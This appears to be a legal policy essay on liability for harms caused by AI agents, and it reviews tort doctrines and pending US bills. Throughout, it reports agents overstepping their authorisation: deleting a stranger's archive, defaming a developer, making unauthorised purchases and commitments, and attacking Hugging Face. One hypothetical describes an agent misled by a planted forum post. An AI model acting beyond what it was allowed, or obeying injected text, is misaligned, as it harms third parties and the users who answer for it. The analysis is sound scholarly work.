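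Existing law is also an obstacle to strict liability. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to users of dangerous things, not sellers. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use can't qualify as abnormally dangerous, and running an agent is becoming common. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song", though it accepts that the idea is understandably attractive when nobody can say what it would mean for a self-driving car to be negligent. A narrower version would help neither of our victims. For example, the model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers only frontier developers and catastrophic harm.

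### Negligence

Negligence is the general default in American law for harm caused by agents, as Lawfare explains. Ryan Calo expects courts to apply it to AI makers, and told Axios that it can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Victims may struggle to prove carelessness while the industry is still working out which precautions are reasonable.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is also the better rule because it can apply wherever a model causes harm. Product liability generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it may not cover models that a company uses internally, gives away or allows someone to steal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test. Negligence can cover all of these situations because the duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on whether or how the model left the company.

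The rule has a serious weakness: when nobody was careless, a victim may have nobody to sue for negligence. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even without grossly negligent design.

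Ramakrishnan accepts two other weaknesses and suggests how judges could fix them. One is that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. He would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. This duty would fit the case of Scott Shambaugh, who says the Rathbun agent invented details about him. It is less certain to help the tradesman, because passing on a rumour without reason to doubt it is closer to carelessness than to lying.

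The other weakness is the cost of proving carelessness. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer, without hearing an expert, that the developer was careless. This could decide whether the stranger in Harm B sues, since an expert on language models might charge more than the $3,000 at stake. The stranger would still have to persuade the judge that deleting someone else's archive was a clear malfunction and not just a bad way of freeing up space.

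A third problem is that developers who investigate the dangers of their models may create evidence against themselves, and negligence law has no easy fix for this. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason for regulators or independent experts to check models in advance, whatever the liability rule.

### The agent as an employee

If vicarious liability covered AI agents as it covers employees, a victim could recover damages even from an owner who had taken every precaution. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes Schneier's argument for treating an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires human writers is responsible for their mistakes, and excusing a company that uses AI would reward it for replacing them.

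A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would go further and make whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. This would include criminal liability, and if no human had intent, a court would look for it in the AI. In the post's example, Anthropic would be liable for its model Claude even when Claude runs on Google's computers, while a private person would be liable for a model they run at home. The tradesman might end up suing a rich company in one case and a hobbyist in the other over the same accusation. One commenter objected that a dog's owner should pay for a bite but that the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten the victim, and the reply was that an AI is much more like an employee than a dog.

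The comparison with employees works less well when the agent strays from its task. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation. A court would probably call that a frolic, so the victim would get nothing from the agent's owner.

Courts would also have to decide what it means for a model to be careless. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, it looks negligent. If it took the answer from an unreliable database its developer supplied, it may have behaved sensibly, in which case the developer would escape vicarious liability even though the mistake was the developer's choice of database.

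An employee also normally takes orders from one employer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer giving a shopping agent instructions, which the user never sees, to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Making the user alone liable for a choice the developer secretly influenced would be odd. Supporters of the employee rule could reply that the user should pay the victim first and then claim against the developer. That works only if the user can afford to pay and can find out what the developer did.

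### Yao's four questions

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to settle such cases by looking at the interaction log. The paper borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act together, though it doesn't claim that an AI really shares a plan with anyone. Yao would have a court pick out the particular step that caused the harm and ask:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
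2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? This includes steps that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment.

When the harmful step was a means to the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, such as a builder who decides how to do the job. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for how the contractors do the work. Unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the harmful step, liability would tend to shift to whoever built or deployed the agent without suitable limits.

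Yao compares an agent that pursued a new goal nobody had approved to an employee on a frolic. The user is then no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, not which of these categories applies.

Yao illustrates the contractor rule with the Davos sponsorship. Sebastian Heyneman had asked his agent for a speaking opportunity or meetings, and while he slept, it agreed to pay for a sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would treat the sponsorship as a method the agent chose, and would look at whether the software let it make such commitments without a spending limit or confirmation. Whether the organiser could enforce the promise is a separate question of contract law.

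Harm B fits the same category. The owner set a goal, the deletion served it, the login allowed it, and the agent destroyed somebody else's property without asking. Under Yao's framework, the stranger would therefore seek compensation from the developer that left approvals off, the non-profit OpenClaw Foundation. The stranger might not be fully compensated if the foundation owes no duty to strangers or has little money.

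Either the owner or the developer could be liable for Harm A. If the owner wanted the agent to take part in the forum, repeating a warning might count as a means to that goal. If the planted post gave the agent a new goal, the agent was on a frolic, and the tradesman would have a strict product liability claim against the developer. But that kind of claim generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, so he might recover nothing.

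### How the framework treats the Shambaugh case

Yao divides the attack on Shambaugh into three stages. First, the operator gave the agent lawful tasks, such as fixing bugs, responding on GitHub and blogging, and let it choose the methods. Then the agent responded to a rejected change with a personal attack, which is closer to a frolic. Finally, it published the attack without anyone reviewing it, which raises the question of whether the software should have required approval.

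The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The instruction to respond without asking would count against them. A developer or deployer could still bear primary responsibility if the system allowed an agent to publish damaging claims without detailed permissions, a review step or a check that it was still pursuing its user's goals. Yao doesn't assign percentages to these shares, and a court might also struggle to do so because the agent's machine is gone.

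A bigger problem is that both comparisons tend to free the operator from liability. Suppose two operators run the same agent. One writes detailed instructions and checks its work every day, while the other asks it to make a name for itself and leaves it unsupervised. Under the contractor test, the first looks more like an employer, who must pay for the agent's mistakes, and the second looks more like a customer, who generally doesn't. The test could therefore reward operators for supervising their agents less.

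Yao's partial answer is that a court can find someone negligent for knowingly switching an agent to autonomous mode, because doing so relaxes their control. But an owner who never looks at the settings hasn't knowingly relaxed control, and in Harms A and B the owner kept the defaults.

Ordinary contractor law also protects the hirer less than the comparison suggests, because a person can still be liable for hiring an obviously unsuitable contractor and for some kinds of dangerous work. More importantly, the victim can sue a human contractor, who may have insurance, whereas an AI agent has neither money nor legal personality. Since American agency law treats a program as its user's instrument, a judge may never reach the contractor test. The four questions would be more useful for deciding whether the owner and the developer each took reasonable care.

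### A duty to keep the log

Yao's method needs evidence, so the paper would require the developer or deployer that controls the recording system to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system. If the records were missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design, assume that complete records would have hurt the party responsible for keeping them, or put the burden of proof on that party.

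With a self-hosted agent, it isn't obvious who this party is. The OpenClaw Foundation decides what the harness records, but the file is on the owner's disk. It would be unfair to hold the foundation responsible when an owner deletes a complete log, or to blame an owner for details the software never recorded. The duty therefore has to be split, with the developer responsible for what the software records and the owner responsible for keeping the log once they know of a possible claim.

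Current American law doesn't go as far as Yao proposes. In federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the person who lost them only if that person meant to deprive the other side of them. Rathbun's operator might say they deleted the machine to stop the agent. A general duty to keep logs would weaken that excuse and reduce the advantage of not knowing what one's agent is doing. It would also reduce privacy, because an agent with access to somebody's email will record a good deal of other people's correspondence.

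### Harm that arises among many agents

A log from one agent may not be enough when several agents contribute to a harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No bot can be a defendant. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang call the result an "accountability chasm".

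Under one proposal, a court would examine three features of each AI system. It would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. The court would then place these findings on a graph that links the systems to their developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, and use the graph to trace and divide the blame. The AI would not become a legal person, and its observable behaviour would serve only as evidence about the choices people made.

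In Harm A, the graph would run from the person who planted the post to the forum, the owner's agent, its model and its harness. It could show, for example, that the harness gave the model no way to tell a stranger's instructions from the owner's. A more capable model may seem to have had more foresight, making its developer look more blameworthy even if the model is safer overall. The third feature, safety, should partly correct for this.

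Suppose forty agents with forty owners had repeated the accusation. Each owner could say that the other thirty-nine posts would have cost the tradesman the same $40,000, so their agent made no difference. American courts have dealt with this kind of argument before, for instance when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed, and they can treat each fire as a cause. But if a court made each owner pay an equal share, the tradesman would have to collect $1,000 from each of forty people, most of whom he probably couldn't identify.

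In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering agents and tying each one to a legal person to address the problem of identity. They leave open whether that person should be strictly liable, including for a swarm that one agent directs. They warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents if there were no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A register would work poorly against the person who planted the post, because that person had good reason not to register.

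### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Another approach places the loss on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Legal scholars call this party the least-cost avoider and associate the idea with Guido Calabresi. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $40,000 loss like the tradesman's, and a confirmation step would cut this to 1 in 5,000. The step would reduce the expected loss from $40 to $8 a year, saving $32 per agent. An operator setting it up individually would spend $20 worth of time. A harness developer could build it in for $50,000 a year, or $5 per agent across 10,000 agents. Either precaution is worth taking because it costs less than it saves, but the developer's costs a quarter as much as the operator's.

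An operator with only $10,000 to lose skips the step, because it costs $20 and reduces their expected payment by only $8, from $10 to $2. The threat of a $40,000 judgment gives them no more reason to take it, because they could never pay more than $10,000. This is a good reason to put at least some of the liability on the developer. However, a developer with little money has the same problem on a larger scale. Its 10,000 agents would cause about ten such losses a year without the step and two with it, and it might go bankrupt either way.

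Negligence and strict liability would both lead a solvent developer to add the step in this example. They differ in who pays for the two losses that still happen. The victims bear them under negligence, because the developer took reasonable care, while strict liability makes the developer pay $80,000 a year. A company could recover that by charging $8 more per agent, but the foundation can't, because OpenClaw is free.

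The calculation assumes everyone knows the probabilities, which nobody does. It also assumes people read the confirmation prompt, but Yao warns that they may get used to clicking through without reading it. It leaves out legal fees and the value people lose when an agent has to stop and wait for them.

It also assumes that every victim finds the right defendant and wins. If only one in four did, the confirmation step would save even a wealthy operator just $8 in expected payments, and that operator would skip it too. The developer would still have a reason to add it, because it can do so for $5 per agent. The developer is also easier to find, which is another argument for making it pay. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

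### Dividing a $40,000 judgment

Suppose a court finds three parties liable to the tradesman and assigns 60% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the harness developer and 10% to the model provider. These percentages are invented, and a real jury would have almost no earlier cases to guide it. The operator can pay only $10,000 of their $24,000 share.

If each party owes only its own share, the tradesman collects $26,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $40,000, because the other two have to cover the missing $14,000. The last column assumes that they split it in proportion to their fault:

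| Party | Share of fault | Owes | Pays if liable only for its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 60% | $24,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Harness developer | 30% | $12,000 | $12,000 | $22,500 |
| Model provider | 10% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $7,500 |
| Tradesman receives | | | $26,000 | $40,000 |

He could also demand all $40,000 from the provider, which would then have to claim from the others. A provider that was 10% at fault might never recover most of what it paid. That seems harsh, but otherwise the tradesman, who did nothing wrong, loses $14,000. The rule would also give providers a reason to require any harness using their models to ask for confirmation. They might instead cut off small, free harnesses, which would be a loss to hobbyists.

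American states differ on joint and several liability. California generally keeps it for economic losses such as lost work. Texas normally applies it only to a defendant who is more than 50% responsible. Here that is the operator who can't pay, so the tradesman would get $26,000. English law generally lets a victim collect the whole loss from any party liable for the same damage.

Some states let a jury assign fault to somebody who isn't in court, such as the person who planted the post. If the jury put half the blame on that person and divided the rest in the same proportions, the operator would owe $12,000, the developer $6,000 and the provider $2,000. If each were liable only for its own share and the operator were still limited to $10,000, the tradesman would receive $18,000.

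These figures apply only if the three parties are legally liable. Dividing fault doesn't remove a host's immunity or create a duty that the foundation doesn't owe. Yao mentions joint and several liability as a tool courts already have, but accepts that a theory of responsibility can't by itself compensate a victim whose defendant has no money.

### Operators without money

Operators may also try to keep their assets out of victims' reach. A commenter on the forum post about no-fault liability predicted that individuals would set up limited liability companies just to run their agents, to shield themselves from criminal liability. That could also make it harder for a victim to collect more than the company owns. Courts sometimes disregard a company that exists only to avoid debts, but proving this costs money and may fail.

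Compulsory insurance would solve much of the problem. A policy covering the full $40,000 would cost at least $40 a year without the confirmation step and $8 with it, so even an operator with $10,000 would save $32 in premiums by spending $20 on the step. The insurer would have to check that the step was switched on. Weil instead proposes compulsory insurance for developers, with more coverage required as models gain more dangerous capabilities. This would be easier to enforce because there are far fewer developers than operators, but it wouldn't necessarily cover an owner's carelessness.

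Haykel discusses a fund that would pay victims quickly without proof of fault. He also considers giving companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their practices. Immunity alone would leave the tradesman worse off, but a legislature could combine it with a fund that companies pay into. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government compensation scheme should be limited to injuries caused by AI. The tradesman would have lost the same $40,000 if a person had spread the lie, but a scheme limited to AI would pay him nothing.

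## Bills and official proposals

Statutes could settle many questions that judges have left open, such as whether a harness developer owes any legal duty to a stranger. Members of the US Congress have proposed several such laws since 2025, but none had passed by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

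### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration holds that existing liability law works better than new rules would. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, attributes this view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to guess which precautions will matter.

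Creators often aren't liable under current law, for instance for purely financial losses like the tradesman's in Harm A. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning fairly describes the gap in the hacking laws, which require intent, but it is too pessimistic about Harm B, where the stranger has a reasonable negligence claim against the agent's owner.

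The administration has also asked companies for promises, and on 29 September AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm. Neither the commitment nor the instruction gives victims a legal basis to sue.

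The day after the executives signed, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed with part of the administration's case. He testified that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already hold AI companies accountable, because judges can adapt old principles to new situations. But he said the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and he urged the senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

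LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm's proposal would cover serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident, and would apply to deployers as well as developers. It would not cover Harm A or Harm B, because nobody was injured in either. Ohm also suggested that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. Some victims can already sue under that law, so the change would help most if it also removed the need to prove that a human intended the attack.

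### The AI LEAD Act

The broadest bill with a published text is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would create a federal product liability claim against the developers of AI systems, and a victim could win in any of four ways:

- The developer took too little care over the design.
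- The developer took too little care over instructions or warnings.
- The product didn't live up to an express promise the developer had made about it.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. The developer is then strictly liable, however careful it was.

The victim would have to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. To prove that a design was defective, the victim would normally have to describe a reasonable alternative, as many states require today. The text attaches this requirement to the first route, which covers carelessness, but uses the language of the fourth, so lawyers would argue over whether the requirement applies to strict liability. A court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and other causes didn't wholly explain it. This could spare the stranger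 in Harm B the cost of an expert.

The bill defines harm unusually broadly, covering property damage, physical injury, serious distress and "financial or reputational injury". The tradesman's lost work would count, a large change from ordinary product liability law and from the new EU directive. The definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that an agent's surprising conduct wasn't part of the product.

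The tradesman would still face difficulties. The bill does not amend Section 230, so a defendant that was immune before could try to claim immunity again. The constitutional rules on defamation would also remain, so a court might let him sue over careless design but refuse to impose strict liability for a false statement on a matter of public concern. The bill's findings describe it as a framework that doesn't implicate expressive speech, which is hard to reconcile with a right to sue for reputational injury.

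Under the bill, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court, and the court could award lawyers' fees. PocketOS, the company whose production data an agent deleted, might not be able to sue, because the bill includes corporations in its definition of a claimant but mentions only individuals and attorneys general in its list of who may sue. A victim would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over older harm, so both of the invented victims could use it if Congress passed it soon enough.

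#### When the owner pays for the developer

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including at home. A deployer is liable as a developer if they intentionally misuse the system or substantially modify it. A change that the developer authorised or should have anticipated isn't a substantial modification. OpenClaw invites its users to edit an agent's personality file, so even an owner who rewrote the file would have a good defence. The owner in Harms A and B has a stronger defence because they kept the default settings.

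If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer who did neither of these things. But if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes this as the deployer standing in for the developer and then seeking repayment from it. That is sensible for a hospital that buys a product from a foreign start-up, but harsh on the owner in Harm B, who could have to pay for a flaw in OpenClaw's design if the foundation had no money. The owner's right to repayment from the foundation would then be worthless. The bill also refers to "the developer" as if there were only one, and does not settle what happens if the foundation is insolvent but the model provider can pay.

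The rule for shared fault is also confusing. When the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Suppose an owner had substantially modified the agent, and a court attributed 60% of the tradesman's $40,000 loss to the owner and 40% to the harness developer. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the tradesman could collect the whole $40,000 from the developer. If the court read the rule as limiting each party's liability to its own portion, he could collect only $16,000 from the developer.

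He could still sue the owner for defamation under state law, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

#### Contract waivers and free software

Neither a developer's contract with a deployer nor online terms and conditions could waive rights, dictate where or how a victim sues, or unreasonably limit liability for harm under the Act. The $100 liability caps in model providers' terms would probably count as unreasonable. The change would mostly help owners who lose money themselves, and victims like the stranger in Harm B who have an account with one of the companies.

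The bill has no exemption for free or open-source software. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for personal or commercial use, and its definition of a person includes an unincorporated group. A volunteer who wrote OpenClaw's default setting for approvals might therefore count as a developer. Volunteers normally rely on a licence that disclaims all liability, but the bill would make such a disclaimer unenforceable if a court treated the licence as a contract or as terms and conditions. Victims could also sue over the disclaimer.

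Foreign developers would also have to appoint a permanent resident of the United States to receive legal papers before making their software available there. This is a minor expense for a company like Moonshot AI, but it might deter a programmer who is publishing a weekend project, as OpenClaw's Austrian founder once was.

Congress could copy the EU's exemption for non-commercial free software. The stranger in Harm B would then probably have a product claim against only the model provider. A narrower exemption could cover individual volunteers but not organisations with commercial sponsors.

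### Liability for hacking by agents

Hawley's newer proposal, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, is the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to make both operators and developers liable when agents hack. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a summary in Chinese, lists three main provisions:

1. An operator faces criminal and civil liability if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
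2. A developer faces the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general can prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit these offences.

The second provision would do the most to address the problem of proving intent in the lawsuits over OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it knew that they could, and a court would only have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. But "should have known" is a test of carelessness, and Murphy has warned that executives could go to prison. Legislatures usually reserve prison for people who meant to do wrong or consciously ignored a serious danger. Congress could address this by keeping the "should have known" test for civil claims and requiring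 a higher one for criminal convictions.

The test for operators is less clear. Roll Call says they would be liable for reckless deployment, which would not require them to know what the agent was going to do. Andrew Bird's agent had already exploited one flaw in his gym's booking system when he asked it about the waitlist. A prosecutor might call the waitlist request reckless, but could hardly prove that Bird knew the agent would remove a stranger.

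On 1 October, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it.

The bill would probably reach neither invented harm, because the agent used a valid login in both.

### The CLAIM Act and the RISE Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a much simpler rule for developers. Her draft CLAIM Act would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. Third parties are people outside the developer's dealings with its customers, like both of the invented victims. Trahan released the text in October 2026,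 and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation, an earlier stage than a bill before a committee.

This proposal is the closest to the strict liability that Weil and other scholars favour. The stranger in Harm B would no longer need to show that a careful developer would have switched on approval prompts, though they would presumably still have to prove that the agent caused the loss. The result would then depend on how "developer" and "harm" are defined. If "developer" means only the company that trained the model, the provider would pay for a default that the foundation chose. If "harm" excludes financial loss, the tradesman would get no compensation, even under strict liability.

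Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the RISE Act, which she introduced in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how their models work and where they fail. It is meant for AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use on a client's behalf. According to NBC News, her office argues that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their products. The bill would not protect developers from liability for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it would not cover self-driving cars.

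The trade makes some sense for professionals. A lawyer who knows a model's weaknesses can check its work, and usually has insurance to compensate a client harmed by a mistake. If a lawyer's agent deleted a client's files, the developer might escape liability and the client would sue the lawyer. The bill gives victims no new claim, and it does little to the existing claims in Harms A and B, because the agent's owner there is a private person who isn't providing a professional service.

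### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals most directly with agents that use their owners' accounts on other people's platforms. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. He is its only sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The details below come from a discussion draft he published in June (Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill's main purpose is to promote competition. In a one-page statement of its aims, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), Warner's office argues that start-ups should be able to offer agents on equal terms with the biggest technology companies.

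#### A right to send an agent

Users of a large online platform would have the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", meaning software they have expressly authorised to act for them within a limited scope. The agent could manage their purchases, posts and settings on the same terms as they can. A platform would count as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Amazon would clearly qualify, but Moltbook, which had under 3 million registered agents in June 2026, would not.

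This would reverse the position Amazon has taken against Perplexity and Meta, since a large platform could no longer ban every outside agent. It would have to provide an interface for them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, though it could charge for heavy use. It could also set security standards and refuse agents that failed to meet them. The agent's provider would then have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

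The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and OpenClaw can too. The bill would give agents a separate means of access, through which a platform could check who they were and what their owners had allowed. In Harm B, that would be better than lending the agent a password, because the owner could authorise it to sort files but not to delete them. This would help only if owners chose narrow permissions and agents used the new means of access.

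#### Registration

Anyone who operates or offers such an agent would first have to register with the FTC. The FTC could let them register by certifying their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, presents registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and a platform could refuse an agent that was unregistered or that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity".

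The draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent on their own behalf. An OpenClaw owner would therefore have to register with a federal regulator before sending the agent to a large platform. The register would help a victim like Scott Shambaugh, who at first had only an account name. It might also lead hobbyists to keep using passwords instead of registering. Moltbook falls below the size threshold, so the owner in Harm A could still send an unregistered agent there.

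#### Loyalty, care and records

The agent would have to protect its user's data and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense or do anything that would foreseeably harm the user. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract or form of consent could waive these duties. A provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure its agents complied.

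Most of these are duties to the user. They would help someone like Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent promised a sponsorship in Davos while he slept, more than a stranger whose files an agent deletes. The duty of care is worded more generally, and the stranger might argue that a prudent person doesn't destroy other people's files. But the draft doesn't give private individuals a right to sue. The FTC would enforce it and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The draft lists users, platforms and agents among those who could file complaints, but not outsiders.

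The duties become odd when the provider is also the user, because a hobbyist in that position would owe loyalty to themselves. The OpenClaw Foundation might count as "offering" an agent, but the FTC's power over non-profits is limited. One heading in the draft mentions non-profit organisations, but the text under it extends the FTC's power only to telecommunications carriers.

The draft would require agents to keep real-time records of what they did and give them to the user on request. This would improve on current practice, since some products keep no detailed log. But the draft gives outsiders no right to see the records. They would still need a court order, and the user could have directed the agent to delete the records by then.

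#### Who bears the loss

Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation, nor does it establish when an agent legally binds its user. The firm gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a far more expensive booking than the user expected. Even if the hotel can prove that the agent was genuine and registered, and the user can prove that they never wanted the room, who pays would still depend on the same uncertain contract law as before.

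Under the June draft, the FTC would set up a working group of federal agencies within 180 days. The group would propose ways to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government" when agents act through fraud, misuse or genuine mistake. Its mandate does not mention private individuals like the stranger in Harm B, and a proposal for preventing mistakes would not necessarily compensate anyone harmed by them.

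There may be a practical reason for leaving liability open. Tech Policy Press noted that the discussion draft assumes some things that are not yet in place, such as agents that reliably protect privacy and security. Losses are hard to divide in advance when nobody knows how well the permissions and records will work. But if Congress required platforms to admit agents before it settled liability, victims would bear the uncertainty in the meantime.

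### Agent identity and Singapore's framework

The AI AGENT Act would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify open protocols for agents or publish its own model standards. The standards would cover permissions that are limited in scope and easy to withdraw, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice when a user withdraws permission, and auditable records.

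NIST had already started work on some of this in February 2026, when it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper discusses how existing login standards could identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to the person who authorised them. It mainly covers agents that organisations run in their own systems, which is an easier problem than dealing with a hobbyist's agent using a public forum.

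A good identity system could show whose agent deleted the archive in Harm B, which the signed requests that ChatGPT Agent already sends cannot do. It would not have stopped Harm A, because an agent with perfect credentials can still be misled by a planted post.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, which would include permanently deleting files.

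Voluntary guidance gives a victim no right to compensation, but it can become evidence in a negligence case. The stranger could cite the framework to show that requiring approval before deletion was a recognised precaution in early 2026. The owner would reply, with some justification, that the framework was written for organisations and that few individuals consult guidance from a Singaporean regulator. The stranger's argument would be stronger against a company that sells a hosted agent.

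A proposed House bill could supply an American equivalent. In *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, Sabin (2026) reported in September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing a bill on security standards for companies to follow. A company that ignored such standards would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care.

### Innovation and state law

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the subcommittee's September hearing, several of Hawley's fellow Republicans made a related point. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must continue to innovate and not fall behind China. Hawley replies that companies will focus more on safety if they have to pay for the damage their products cause.

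The strength of the objection depends on the bill. A duty to take reasonable care over design adds little to the liability of a company that could already be sued for negligence over physical injuries. Liability for every financial or reputational loss is a much bigger change, and the strict rule in the CLAIM Act could cost developers even more, especially those that give their software away.

Companies that release model weights can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. None of the liability bills here would ban them, but a court applying the Hawley-Murphy bill would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if its developer knows that users can remove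 it.

The bills also differ on whether states may add stronger protections. The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum and let states exceed it, so California could keep its ban on the autonomy defence. The AI AGENT Act would override only inconsistent state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

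A single national rule would be easier for a small developer to follow than fifty different ones. The effect on victims would depend largely on what counts as a state AI law. California's ban might disappear, while negligence and defamation law, which applies to everyone, would more likely survive. If the new duty of care didn't let individuals sue, a Californian victim could lose the benefit of the ban without gaining a new claim.

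### The proposals applied to the two harms
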